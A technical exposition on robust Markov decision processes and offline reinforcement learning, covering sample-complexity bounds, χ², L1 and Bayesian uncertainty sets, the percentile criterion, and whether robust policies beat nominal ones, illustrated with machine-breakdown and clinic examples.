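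Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, used this argument to improve the bound on the error in the estimated optimal values. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, the expected discounted sum of the one-step standard deviations is at most √(2/(1−γ)³). Assuming the largest possible standard deviation at every step gives a bound of 1/(2(1−γ)²). At γ = 0.99 the two bounds are 1,414 and 5,000, so the variance argument reduces the number of samples by a factor of 12.5. At γ = 0.9 they are 45 and 50, so the argument hardly helps. With the variance argument, the required n grows like 1/(1−γ)³ instead of 1/(1−γ)⁴ as γ approaches 1.

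This is consistent with the simulation lemma, whose factor of 1/(1−γ)² was unavoidable, because the lemma takes the model error as given and sampling doesn't produce large errors where they would do the most harm. At γ = 0.99, if the machine breaks down 1% of the time, an error in that rate changes the machine's value by 2,500 times as much. But the rate's standard error is only 0.1/√n, so the value's standard error is about 250/√n. If the machine breaks down half the time, the rate's standard error is five times larger, but the machine is worth only 2 and its value's standard error is 1.9/√n.

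### A set whose worst case follows the variance

An L1 ball can't take advantage of low variance, because its worst case moves the same amount of probability however rarely the value changes. A χ² ball can. Suppose 𝒫(s,a) contains the vectors q for which the sum of (q(s′) − p̂(s′))²/p̂(s′) is at most ρ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\hat p\cdot V-q\cdot V=\sum_{s'}\frac{\hat p(s')-q(s')}{\sqrt{\hat p(s')}}\,\sqrt{\hat p(s')}\,\bigl(V(s')-\hat p\cdot V\bigr)\;\le\;\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(V)}$$

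With ρ proportional to log(SA/δ)/n, this has the same form as the main term in Bernstein's inequality, so taking the worst case lowers the value estimate by about as much as sampling error is likely to have raised it.

The bound is exact when the worst case can lower each probability in proportion to how far the state's value exceeds the average. If ρ is large, this would make some probabilities negative, so the real worst case is milder. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) states that variance formulas for the χ² worst case require additional conditions.

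Wang and colleagues compare a set that contains the true model with one that need not. Their containing set is an L1 ball of radius √(S log(SA/δ)/(2n)), converted from total variation, where n is the pair's own count. In the running example at n = 1,000 this is 0.173, close to the 0.161 used so far. As the previous section reported, it leads to a requirement of order S²C/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples in all, where C is the coverage coefficient. Their smaller set is a χ² ball of radius

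$$\rho=\frac{48}{n}\log\frac{4SAN}{(1-\gamma)\delta}$$

With it, the requirement falls to order SC/((1−γ)³ε²), ignoring logarithms. Using only one direction in the proof removes one factor of S, and the total-variance argument removes one factor of 1/(1−γ).

Their proof splits the gap into two differences: the optimal policy's true value minus R, and R minus the robust policy's true value. Containment made the second difference negative. Here it may be positive, so they split it again, into the amount by which the worst case lowers the nominal value and the sampling error in that value. The reduction, √(ρ Var), cancels the main part of the sampling error. They handle the dependence on the data by extending the absorbing-state construction to robust MDPs, with a grid of N points.

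The theorem holds only once N exceeds a threshold of order 1/((1−γ)SCμ²), where μ is the smallest nonzero share of the data for any state-action pair. This threshold, often called a burn-in cost, doesn't depend on ε, so for small enough ε the other requirement on N is larger, which is why Wang and colleagues call their result asymptotically optimal.

The threshold depends on the rarest pair in the dataset, even if the optimal policy never uses it. In the running example at γ = 0.9, with C = 2 and equal counts, the threshold is 200 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If one pair off the optimal path accounts for only one in 10,000 samples, C hardly changes but the threshold rises to 50 million. When the set contains the true model, such a pair does no harm, because its low worst-case value is a true lower bound. But a χ² ball centred on a few lucky samples may miss the bad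 outcomes.

The constants in the proof are also large. For a gap of 1 at γ = 0.9 with C = 2, they require about 400 billion samples, compared with 1.3 billion for the containing set. The smaller set's theorem is better only when S/(1−γ) reaches the tens of thousands. The "smaller" set is also not always smaller. Wang and colleagues say that it is a subset of the containing set, but by their own constants this can hold only with at least about 100 states. In the running example at n = 1,000 and γ = 0.9, the χ² ball can extend to an L1 distance of 0.97, more than five times as far as the L1 ball.

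Their experiments are more favourable to the method, though they don't test the theorem's main claim. They used a random MDP with 30 states and 20 actions, and a 4×4 grid game in which the player crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes. For each, they generated one dataset with uniformly random actions and another in which half the actions were optimal and half came from a randomly chosen action. They added 40 samples at a time and averaged ten runs. The robust policy reached the optimum with relatively little data, at a similar rate to a method that penalises rewards. The nominal policy improved much more slowly and sometimes converged to a suboptimal one. But they plotted only one robust method, so the results don't show how much the χ² ball improves on the L1 ball.

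### How few samples could be enough

A planner can use a lower bound on the number of samples to see how much a better method could still reduce that number. The hardest known examples are again machines that break down. Zurek and Chen consider S−1 machines, each with A operating modes and the same rewards as before. In most modes the machine survives each period with probability γ. One known mode per machine has a survival probability of γ + ε′/2, and one hidden mode of one machine has γ + ε′, where ε′ = (1−γ)²ε.

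Breakdowns have probability about 1−γ, so detecting a difference of ε′ takes about (1−γ)/ε′² samples, which equals 1/((1−γ)³ε²). Any of the roughly SA modes could be the hidden one, so the planner has to test them all. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, distinguishing a breakdown rate of 0.9% from 1% takes on the order of 10,000 samples per mode.

Azar and colleagues had already stated a lower bound of order SA·log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) for estimating the optimal values, and they repeated it in their 2013 journal paper. Zurek and Chen found gaps in the 2013 proof. It assumes that samples from one state-action pair give no information about another, although the pairs in its examples share an unknown parameter. It also treats estimation errors at different pairs as independent, which can fail when the planner chooses what to sample next based on earlier results. Zurek and Chen prove the bound for choosing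 a policy, provided that the planner fixes the sample counts in advance. These gaps do not cast doubt on the cubic dependence on the horizon, because a 2020 lower bound that they also list has the same power, allows adaptive sampling, and lacks only the factor SA inside the logarithm.

For a fixed dataset with uneven coverage, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved the corresponding lower bound, of order SC/((1−γ)³ε²), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), treating perfect coverage, C = 1, separately. Wang and colleagues match this lower bound once their dataset passes the threshold.

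Other methods reach the same rate without a burn-in threshold. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Li and colleagues do this by subtracting a variance-based penalty from the estimated values. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that their guarantee covers every target gap up to the maximum of 1/(1−γ). *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) applies similar constructions to fixed datasets to maximise average reward. The threshold is therefore not inherent to the problem, but none of these results shows that a robust policy with a rectangular set can avoid it.

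When every pair has the same number of samples, even the nominal policy is optimal in this sense. Azar and colleagues' 2013 analysis proved it only for gaps below about 1/√((1−γ)S), and Agarwal and colleagues extended it to gaps up to 1/√(1−γ). Zurek and Chen cover the full range and prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the nominal policy's gap is at most

$$37\sqrt{\frac{\log(16SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\,n}}$$

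The table compares this with the containment bound γβ/(1−γ)², which holds for both the robust and the nominal policy. The table shows how many samples per pair guarantee a gap of at most 10% of the maximum value, for A = 2 and δ = 0.05.

| States (S) | γ | Containment bound | Zurek and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 209,000 | 12 million |
| 10 | 0.99 | 25 million | 120 million |
| 10 | 0.999 | 2.6 billion | 1.2 billion |
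| 1,000 | 0.9 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.4 billion | 183 million |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 140 billion | 1.8 billion |

The better rate helps in large problems with long horizons, but in the running example the cruder containment argument gives the stronger guarantee at both discount factors. Zurek and Chen describe their upper and lower bounds as matching up to constants, though those constants differ by a factor of almost 100 million. The theory therefore establishes how the number of samples required grows with S, A, γ and ε, but it is of very little use for estimating how many a particular planner needs.

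### What a smaller set no longer guarantees

If the set contains the true model, a policy's worst case over the set is a lower bound on its true return. This holds for every policy, so a manager can replace the computed policy with another and still have a valid bound. A set built for one value function guarantees a lower bound only on that function's expected value at the next state.

In the example with 1,000 equally likely next states, an L1 error of 0.74 means that p̂ overestimates the total probability of some group of states by 0.37. If another policy's value is high in that group and low elsewhere, the nominal model overstates its next-step value by 37% of the range. The worst case over the smaller ball subtracts only 7%, so this policy's robust value can be far too high.

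A planner can certify J policies chosen in advance by adding log J to the logarithm, which is a small increase for a short list. But there are A^S deterministic policies, so certifying them all this way adds S log A. With two actions, this is S log 2, the same amount that covering every subset of states added for the L1 ball.

The previous section's computed bound on the gap, U − R, also relied on the set containing the true model. To use this bound with a smaller set, the planner needs the opposite inequality in the direction of the optimistic values U, for every action, not just the chosen ones.

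The robust value computed from Wang and colleagues' set can exceed the true value, even for the policy chosen with that set, so it isn't a strict guarantee. Their χ² distance divides by p̂, so the set rules out any transition missing from the data, as described earlier. If 1,000 samples of the machine contain no breakdown, the robust value at γ = 0.99 equals the nominal value of 100, but the true value is 91. This error falls like 1/n, fast enough to be negligible in their theorem once there are enough data. For the same samples, the L1 ball gives a value of 11, which is very pessimistic but is a valid lower bound.

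A planner can choose a policy with the smaller set, then compute a valid lower bound for that policy with the set that contains the true model.

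## Can prior knowledge or a better shape make the set smaller?

Prior knowledge and a better shape can both shrink the set, but each adds an assumption or a calculation that can go wrong. The sets described so far must work for every possible true model, including implausible ones. A Bayesian planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over models expressing the planner's beliefs before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The set then only has to contain enough of the posterior probability.

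### Sets built from a posterior

The usual prior for a vector of probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter for each next state. To update it, the planner adds the observed counts to the parameters. In Petrik and Russell's example with three next states, the prior is Dirichlet(1,1,1), which treats all probability vectors as equally likely. After three, two and five observed transitions to those states, the posterior is Dirichlet(4,3,6).

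For each state-action pair, the planner builds a credible region, which is an L1 ball around the posterior mean just large enough to hold a share 1 − δ/(SA) of the posterior. No formula gives the radius, so the planner estimates it by simulation. It draws M vectors from the posterior, computes each one's L1 distance from the mean, sorts the distances in increasing order, and uses the one at rank (1 − δ/(SA))M, rounded up, as the radius.

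In the clinic example, suppose the planner considers all recovery rates equally likely before seeing any data. After three recoveries out of three, the posterior density of the new treatment's rate q is 4q³, with mean 0.8. If each treatment gets half of δ = 0.05, the credible region for the new treatment contains every rate above 40%. Its L1 radius is 0.80, compared with 1.71 from the Weissman inequality. The new treatment's worst-case value rises from 0.9 to 3.6. The standard treatment's worst-case value rises only from 4.95 to 5.1, because its rate was already estimated precisely from 1,000 records. The robust policy still chooses the standard treatment.

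The new radius comes with a Bayesian guarantee, which takes the dataset as given and averages over the models that might have produced it, weighted by the posterior. A frequentist guarantee instead covers all the datasets that a fixed true model might produce. If the new treatment's true recovery rate is 39%, all three patients recover with probability 5.9%, and the credible region then misses the true rate, although its stated failure probability is 2.5%. The region is less likely to fail at most other rates, and its failure probability averaged over the prior is exactly 2.5%.

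A prior helps most when it ties many probabilities to a few unknowns. In one of Petrik and Russell's problems, the next state is a shop's remaining stock, and demand follows a normal distribution with a known spread, so the mean demand is the only unknown and determines all the next-state probabilities. There, credible regions were much smaller than Weissman balls. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem about swimming against a current, credible regions with a uniform prior helped only slightly.

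### The percentile criterion

A posterior also suggests a more direct goal. The planner can look for the policy with the highest return that it reaches with posterior probability at least 1−δ:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{such that}\quad \Pr\left[\,V(\pi)\ge y \mid \text{data}\,\right]\ge 1-\delta$$

This is the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010). The planner maximises the median return when δ = 0.5 and the worst return that the posterior allows when δ = 0. According to Behzadian and colleagues, Delage and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard.

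Optimising the percentile is hard because a standard NP-hard problem can be reduced to it. Given n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of its conditions holds, the task is to decide whether any assignment of truth values satisfies a share 1−δ of the clauses. Make each variable a state with two actions, "true" and "false", and let the system pass through these states in order. Let the posterior consist of one equally likely model per clause. In a clause's model, an action that satisfies the clause leads to a state that gives reward 1 at every step forever, and any other action leads to the next variable. After the last variable comes a state with no reward. A deterministic policy is then an assignment of truth values. It earns at least γⁿ/(1−γ) in the models whose clauses it satisfies and nothing in the rest, so optimising the percentile would reveal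 whether the required assignment exists.

Robust MDPs can avoid this problem. If a set holds at least 1−δ of the posterior probability, a policy's worst-case return over the set is a lower bound on its percentile. The ideal set for a policy contains exactly the models in which the policy earns at least its percentile. This set differs from policy to policy and is rarely rectangular, so the bound can be loose.

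### Fitting the set to the value function

The previous section showed that a lower bound requires pessimism only in the direction of the robust value function R. A Bayesian planner treats the data as fixed, so R is also fixed and only the true model is uncertain.

Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), uses this fact. For a value function v, let g(v) be the level that p·v reaches or exceeds with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA). A vector q is pessimistic enough for v if q·v is at most g(v), and a set is safe for v if it contains at least one such vector. The algorithm works as follows:

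1. Start a list with one value function.
2. For each state-action pair, find the smallest L1 ball, with its centre free to move, that is safe for every value function on the list. This is a linear program.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls to get a new value function R.
4. If every ball is also safe for R, stop. Otherwise, add R to the list and return to step 2.

While the list has one entry, the smallest ball is a single, slightly pessimistic vector that may hold far less than 95% of the posterior. When the algorithm stops, R is a lower bound on the chosen policy's true value with posterior probability at least 1−δ. The algorithm may never stop, so Petrik and Russell suggest using the credible region for any pair that still fails the test. This changes R, so the planner must test the other pairs again, but after at most SA replacements every pair has a credible region and the bound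 is valid.

If the machine from earlier sections yields 1,000 samples without a breakdown, a planner with a uniform prior believes with probability 99.75% that the breakdown rate is below 0.6%. At γ = 0.99, this limit gives a robust value of 63, compared with 11 for the L1 ball and a true value of 91. Little of the improvement comes from the prior, because the frequentist Clopper–Pearson method, which uses no prior, gives almost the same limit.

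Petrik and Russell first tested RSVF on a single transition to five states with values 1 to 5, at 95% confidence. They drew the true probabilities from the prior and averaged over 200 simulated datasets. The RSVF bound exceeded the true value about 5% of the time, as intended. The bounds from the credible region and the Weissman ball never did, because they are lower than 95% confidence requires. If 100 observations fall evenly on the five states, for example, lowering the expected value by 0.23 is enough, but the credible region lowers it by about 0.5 and the Weissman ball by 0.72. The credible region's reduction is nearly four standard errors, so its bound would very rarely exceed the true value.

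On RiverSwim and a model of a growing pest population, RSVF again gave tighter bounds than credible regions. But none of the robust methods' bounds ever exceeded the true value, so even RSVF is too cautious in problems with many states. The error measure in these experiments compares the computed bound with the optimal policy's true return, so a smaller error means a tighter bound but not necessarily a better policy.

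Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the inner minimum over a ball in the robust Bellman equation with a low percentile of the action's one-step return under the posterior. The recursion is still a γ-contraction. They also allow each percentile a failure probability of δ/S instead of δ/(SA), because the bound concerns only the action that the policy takes in each state.

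With plenty of data, any credible region provably extends further than this method requires in at least one direction. For a single state-action pair with a 5% failure probability, it extends at least 2.5 times as far as required with ten states, 6.7 times with 100 and 20 times with 1,000, so the ratio grows like √S. This saving is the Bayesian counterpart of the one that frequentist sets gain from considering only one direction.

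### The width of the set and how to reduce it

Behzadian and colleagues keep the requirement that the set hold 1−δ of the posterior, but change its shape. Their starting point is a bound that depends on the set's width along the value function, which is the largest difference in q·R between two vectors q in the set. In the units used here, their proof gives

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_R)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\;\max_{q,q'\in\mathcal P(s,a)}(q-q')\cdot R$$

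The robust policy chooses the action with the highest worst-case value, so R(s) is at least the worst-case value of the optimal policy's action. If the true vector is in the set, that action's true one-step value, computed with R, exceeds R(s) by at most γ times the width. Summing this difference over the effective horizon gives the factor 1/(1−γ).

The theorem is stated for the percentile criterion, where the same expression limits how far the robust value falls below the best achievable percentile. This limit follows from two inequalities, each of which holds with probability at least 1−δ. The optimal policy's true value is at most the robust value plus the bound, and it is at least the best percentile, because the optimal policy does at least as well as the policy that achieves that percentile. Since δ is below one half, both inequalities must hold together in some model, so the best percentile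 is at most the robust value plus the bound.

A plain L1 ball treats an error in every next state's probability alike, although errors matter most for states with extreme values. Behzadian and colleagues therefore give each next state a weight w(s′) and limit the weighted error:

$$\sum_{s'} w(s')\,|q(s')-\hat p(s')| \le \psi$$

A large weight on a state keeps the set narrow in that state's probability. For any number λ, the width is at most 2ψ times the largest value of |R(s′) − λ|/w(s′). If the squared weights must sum to one, the weights that minimise this bound are proportional to |R(s′) − λ|. For the other shape, which limits the largest weighted error in any one probability, the best weights are proportional to the cube root of |R(s′) − λ|. An earlier paper, *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019), posed the problem as choosing the weights with the best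 worst-case value for a fixed ψ. But changing the weights changes how much posterior probability the set contains, so Behzadian and colleagues recompute ψ after choosing the weights.

They illustrate the method with one uncertain transition to three outcomes. Two outcomes pay 0.25 and the third pays −1, and the posterior is Dirichlet(10,10,1). At 80% confidence, they report that the guarantee rises from −0.06 with a plain ball to 0.16 with a weighted one, or from 0.75 to 0.93 if rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The guarantee rises because the largest allowed probability of the bad outcome falls from 25% to 7%.

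These figures overstate the gain. Under the posterior, the probability of the bad outcome is below 7.7% with 80% confidence, so the exact percentile is 0.153 and no valid set can guarantee 0.16. With the example's printed weights and size, the weighted set allows a probability of 13% and guarantees only about 0.08. Lobo and colleagues recomputed the plain ball and got 0.025 instead of −0.06. Weighting still helps, but the improvement is closer to 0.06 than to 0.22.

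The improvement also depends on λ, which is 0 for the example's weights. If λ were halfway between the highest and lowest values, all three weights would be equal and there would be no improvement.

### What the experiments measured

Behzadian and colleagues tested the method on five problems: RiverSwim, replacing a deteriorating machine, controlling a pest population, managing inventory, and balancing a pole on a cart. The table gives their normalised losses at δ = 0.05. To calculate the loss, they subtract the robust value from the nominal policy's value in the nominal model, then divide by the absolute value of that nominal value. "Largest-error" sets limit the largest error in any one probability.

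| Guarantee and set | RiverSwim | Machine | Pests | Inventory | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, plain L1 | 0.60 | 1.56 | 5.24 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian, weighted L1 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Bayesian, plain largest-error | 0.60 | 1.56 | 5.50 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian, weighted largest-error | 0.31 | 0.39 | 3.10 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Frequentist, plain L1 | 0.80 | 5.83 | 5.66 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
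| Frequentist, weighted L1 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 5.55 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Frequentist, plain largest-error | 0.76 | 3.45 | 5.65 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Frequentist, weighted largest-error | 0.43 | 0.94 | 5.56 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

The meaning of a loss above 1 depends on the sign of the nominal value. In the inventory problem, the nominal value is a profit of 163, so a loss of 1.05 puts the guarantee at about −9, and the planner can't rule out losing money. The machine and pest problems have only costs, so their nominal values are negative, and a loss of 1.56 means that the guaranteed limit on costs is 2.56 times the nominal cost. Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 would prevent any loss from exceeding 1, but it wouldn't change the ratio between two methods' losses on the same problem.

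That ratio is the better measure of improvement. Behzadian and colleagues report that weighting reduced the loss by an average factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian setting and 1.6 in the frequentist one (geometric means, which match the L1 rows). The Bayesian average depends partly on cart-pole, for which the raw returns in their appendix imply losses of 0.66 and 0.26 instead of 0.77 and 0.12. With the appendix's figures for all five problems, the Bayesian average is 2.3.

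The frequentist average comes mostly from the machine problem, without which it would be about 1.1. The weighted version of the Weissman inequality explains why the others improved so little. With the weights sorted from largest to smallest, it requires

$$2SA\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}2^{S-i}\,e^{-n\psi^2/(2w_i^2)}\;\le\;\delta$$

The largest weight dominates this sum, so ψ has to grow roughly in proportion to that weight. This cancels nearly all of the reduction in the bound on the width. A Bayesian planner avoids this by computing ψ from posterior draws instead of a worst-case inequality.

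Some of the improvement may come from knowing which transitions are impossible rather than from the weights themselves. Behzadian and colleagues describe excluding these transitions as a step in optimising the weights, but a plain ball could exclude them just as well. If the plain sets didn't, the comparison also includes the benefit of that knowledge.

A better guarantee in the table doesn't always come with a much better policy. Lobo and colleagues tested the policies by computing their 5th-percentile returns over posterior models held out from training. In the inventory problem, policies from plain L1 credible regions earned 370, those from weighted L1 regions 454, and those from the percentile method 458. In the larger of two pest problems, the same three methods earned −6,013 (with a margin of about ±1,180), −5,408 and −4,577. All three earned between 67 and 69 in RiverSwim, where the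 plain Weissman ball earned 52. Weighting the largest-error sets made no difference in the inventory problem.

### What rectangularity costs

A rectangular set lets every state-action pair take its worst vector at once. Each of these vectors may be plausible alone, but the combination usually isn't, because independent estimates rarely all err in the harmful direction. This explains why none of the bounds failed in Petrik and Russell's larger problems.

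With enough data for a normal approximation, the error in a fixed policy's value is about γ/(1−γ) times the occupancy-weighted average of its one-step errors. Suppose the one-step value has the same standard error in all ten states of the running example, and the policy spends equal time in each. Independent errors then partly cancel, and their average has a standard error √10 times smaller than one state's. The worst-case errors in a rectangular set all have the same sign, so they don't cancel.

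The table shows how far each method lowers this average at δ = 0.05, in standard errors of one state's one-step value.

| Method | Time divided among ten states | Nearly all time in one state |
|---|---|---|
| Exact percentile of one fixed policy | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Separate percentile in each state | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Rectangular set that contains the true model (KL) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Joint set that contains the true model (KL) | 4.6 | 14.6 |

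For the policy that uses all ten states, separate percentiles are five times as pessimistic as necessary. This ratio grows at least as fast as √S for policies that use all states equally.

The joint set in the last row limits the total KL divergence over all pairs. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proposed sets of this kind, which require the likelihood of the whole observed history to be close to its maximum, with a threshold taken from the large-sample χ² distribution. The set therefore excludes models in which many estimates are badly wrong at once. In the running example, 2n·D may total at most 212 over the 20 pairs. A rectangular KL set allows 25.5 for each pair, so a worst case that changes only the ten pairs a policy uses can reach 255.

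The table also shows that linking the pairs is not enough to make the set much less pessimistic. The joint set must contain all 180 unknown numbers, so its total allowance is large, and the worst case can apply all of it to one state. For a policy that stays mostly in one state, the joint set is almost three times as pessimistic as the rectangular one. Even for the policy that uses all states, it is only 9% less pessimistic. Most of the possible reduction in pessimism comes from requiring a bound for one policy instead of requiring the set to contain all 180 numbers.

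Joint sets are also much harder to compute with. Even evaluating one policy's worst case can be NP-hard, and the robust recursion may converge to the wrong value. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem therefore used conic programs, a tractable kind of convex optimisation, which give a conservative answer. Lobo and colleagues mention two existing compromises, one that limits how often the transition probabilities may deviate from their estimates and one that models correlations between the errors. They point out that most of this work still starts from weak concentration bounds or credible regions, so the sets remain large.

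### Where the Bayesian guarantees can fail

A wrong prior can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the clinic's planner trusts an early report and adds ten imaginary recoveries to the uniform prior. After the three real recoveries, the credible region for the new treatment's recovery rate starts at 77%, the treatment's worst-case value is 6.9, and the robust policy switches to it. If the real recovery rate is 50%, the policy earns 4.5, far below its supposed lower bound. Data from more patients would correct the mistake, but three patients are too few to outweigh the prior.

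A prior can also add information that nobody intended. If a system has 100 states but each action can lead to only three of them, a Dirichlet prior with every parameter equal to 1 still gives weight to the other 97. After 20 samples for a state-action pair, the posterior mean assigns 81% of the probability to those impossible next states. With ten states and 1,000 samples per pair, the same prior accounts for only 1% of the estimate. Petrik and Russell's single-transition test drew the true model from the prior, so it doesn't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

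In the Bayesian setting, a planner who knows the posterior exactly can use the same data to choose the weights and ψ, because the data are fixed. The frequentist inequality, however, requires weights that don't depend on the data. Behzadian and colleagues acknowledge this but reuse the data anyway. They write that reuse "does compromise" the guarantees in practice, although the context suggests they meant "does not". Splitting the data, as described earlier, avoids the reuse.

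A more serious weakness of their experiments is that, according to the appendix, they drew only 20 models from the posterior for each set. At δ = 0.05, the sorting procedure always picks the largest of the 20 distances, and a new posterior draw lies farther out than that about one time in 21. RiverSwim has 12 state-action pairs, so the posterior probability that all 12 true vectors lie in their balls averages about 56% instead of 95%. For the 20 pairs of the running example, it would be 38%. Petrik and Russell used 1,000 draws per pair, which would bring the running example to about 94%. As a rule, the planner needs several times SA/δ draws, or a few thousand for 20 pairs.

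Once the planner has chosen a policy, sampling can also avoid most of the conservatism that rectangularity adds. The planner draws new models from the posterior, computes the policy's value in each by solving a system of linear equations, and takes a low percentile of those values as a lower bound. With 1,000 draws, the 5th percentile is about the 50th-lowest value, and taking the 38th-lowest allows for sampling error. This bound can be much higher than the robust value because errors at different state-action pairs cancel in the sampled models, as they would in reality. It applies only to the chosen policy and still depends on the prior.

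The same draws can bound the suboptimality gap if the planner also computes the optimal policy's value in each model. In the clinic, with a uniform prior and an assumed rate of 60% for the standard treatment, the robust policy's gap is below 3.5 with 95% posterior probability, compared with the bound of 4.05 computed from the optimistic and robust values. The posterior also gives an 87% chance that the new treatment is better, even though the robust policy rejects it.

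## Is the robust policy better than the one that trusts the estimate?

The robust policy is not always better than the nominal policy, which trusts the estimate. If every state-action pair has about the same number of samples, the two policies have the same guarantee and may be identical. If some actions have few samples, the robust policy avoids overrated actions but also misses good ones. Which policy does better then depends mainly on whether the data cover the good actions or the bad ones.

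### The nominal policy's guarantee

Write V̂(π) for a policy's value in the nominal model and π_N for the nominal policy. The nominal policy's suboptimality gap is the sum of three differences:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_N)=\bigl[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\bigr]+\bigl[\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi_N)\bigr]+\bigl[\hat V(\pi_N)-V(\pi_N)\bigr]$$

The middle difference is never positive, because π_N is optimal in the nominal model. Each of the other two differences compares one policy's values in two models that are at most β apart, so it is at most γβ/(2(1−γ)²) by the simulation lemma. Adding these two limits gives γβ/(1−γ)², the bound that Petrik and colleagues prove for the nominal policy. The proof for the robust policy bounds only one difference, but the two models in that difference can be 2β apart, so the bound is the same.

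With equal radii, the two policies can coincide. If the estimate gives the most valuable next state a probability of at least β/2 for every state-action pair, the worst case lowers the expected next value by the same amount for every pair, β/2 times the range of the values. This doesn't change which action is best, so the robust policy is the nominal policy with a lower stated value. In the running example at n = 1,000, β/2 is 0.08, so this happens if all the estimated probabilities are 0.1.

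With uneven data, the bound on the nominal policy's gap becomes

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\sum_s d^*(s)\,\beta\bigl(s,\pi^*(s)\bigr)+\sum_s d_N(s)\,\beta\bigl(s,\pi_N(s)\bigr)\right]$$

where d_N is the nominal policy's occupancy in the true model. The robust bound has twice the first sum and no second one. In the earlier example, the average radius along the optimal path was 0.031 and the other actions had a radius of 0.51. If the nominal policy always chooses those other actions, its bound at γ = 0.9 is 24, which is useless because no value exceeds 10. The robust bound is 2.7. But if the nominal policy stays with actions that have 100,000 samples each, its bound is 2.1, slightly better than the robust one. The planner can't rely on this in advance, because the nominal policy tends to favour overrated actions with few samples.

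### How a few samples mislead each policy

Suppose a machine has two modes. The standard mode earns 0.6 per period and never breaks down, so at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 it is worth 6. The fast mode earns 1 per period but has an unknown probability q of permanently breaking the machine each period, so it is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.9q). The fast mode is better if q is below 7.4%. The owner has tried the fast mode for only five periods.

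If none of the five trials ended in a breakdown, the fast mode has an estimated value of 10 and the nominal policy uses it. If at least one did, the nominal policy chooses the standard mode. The L1 ball at 95% confidence allows a breakdown probability of 61% even after five trials without a breakdown, so the robust policy always chooses the standard mode.

| True breakdown probability | True value, fast mode | Chance that the nominal policy uses it | Average loss, nominal | Loss, robust |
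|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 33% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 90% | 0.2 | 2.5 |

In this small example, the nominal policy loses less in its worse case than the robust policy does in its own. That changes if there are more actions that have rarely been tried. With ten fast modes, each with a 20% breakdown probability, there is a 98% chance that at least one has no breakdowns in its five trials. The nominal policy then uses such a mode, and its average loss rises to 2.4.

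The robust policy's mistake can last a long time. If the true breakdown probability is 2%, the owner typically needs about 630 trials before the L1 ball excludes probabilities above 7.4%. A one-sided exact binomial interval would allow the fast mode after 39 trials without a breakdown, so some of this caution comes from the L1 ball's shape rather than from robustness itself.

### Penalising rewards instead of changing the model

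Much of the research on this question uses penalties instead of uncertainty sets. In a bandit, a problem with one state and several actions ("arms"), the planner can choose the arm with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB), which is its average observed reward minus a margin that shrinks with its number of samples. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with the usual rule for online learning, which adds the margin to encourage exploration. The LCB rule is the robust policy for a set that gives each arm's mean its own interval, because the worst case in an interval is its lower end. It also has the same kind of guarantee. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, the planner's loss comes only from underestimating the optimal policy's value, not from errors on other arms.

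With many states, the robust Bellman equation can still be written with a penalty, as Wang and colleagues point out:

$$V(s)=\max_a\bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\hat p(s,a)\cdot V-b(s,a,V)\bigr],\qquad b(s,a,V)=\gamma\Bigl[\hat p(s,a)\cdot V-\min_{q\in\mathcal P(s,a)}q\cdot V\Bigr]$$

This penalty depends on V. For an L1 ball, it equals γβ/2 times the range of V if the estimate gives the best next state a probability of at least β/2. A simpler method subtracts a fixed amount from each reward. Petrik and colleagues' version subtracts γβ/(2(1−γ)), in the units used here. This amount equals the penalty from the inner minimum only if the values span the full range from 0 to 1/(1−γ) and the best next state meets the same condition. Otherwise the fixed amount is larger. Petrik and colleagues prove that the penalised value never exceeds the robust value.

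The penalised value can be far below the robust value. After 1,000 periods without a breakdown, the machine from earlier sections had a robust value of 11 at γ = 0.99. The fixed penalty is 8 per period and the machine earns only 1, so the penalised value is about −696. This is a valid lower bound, but the planner already knew that no value is below zero. A minimum over probability vectors can't be this low, because it never falls below the value of the worst next state.

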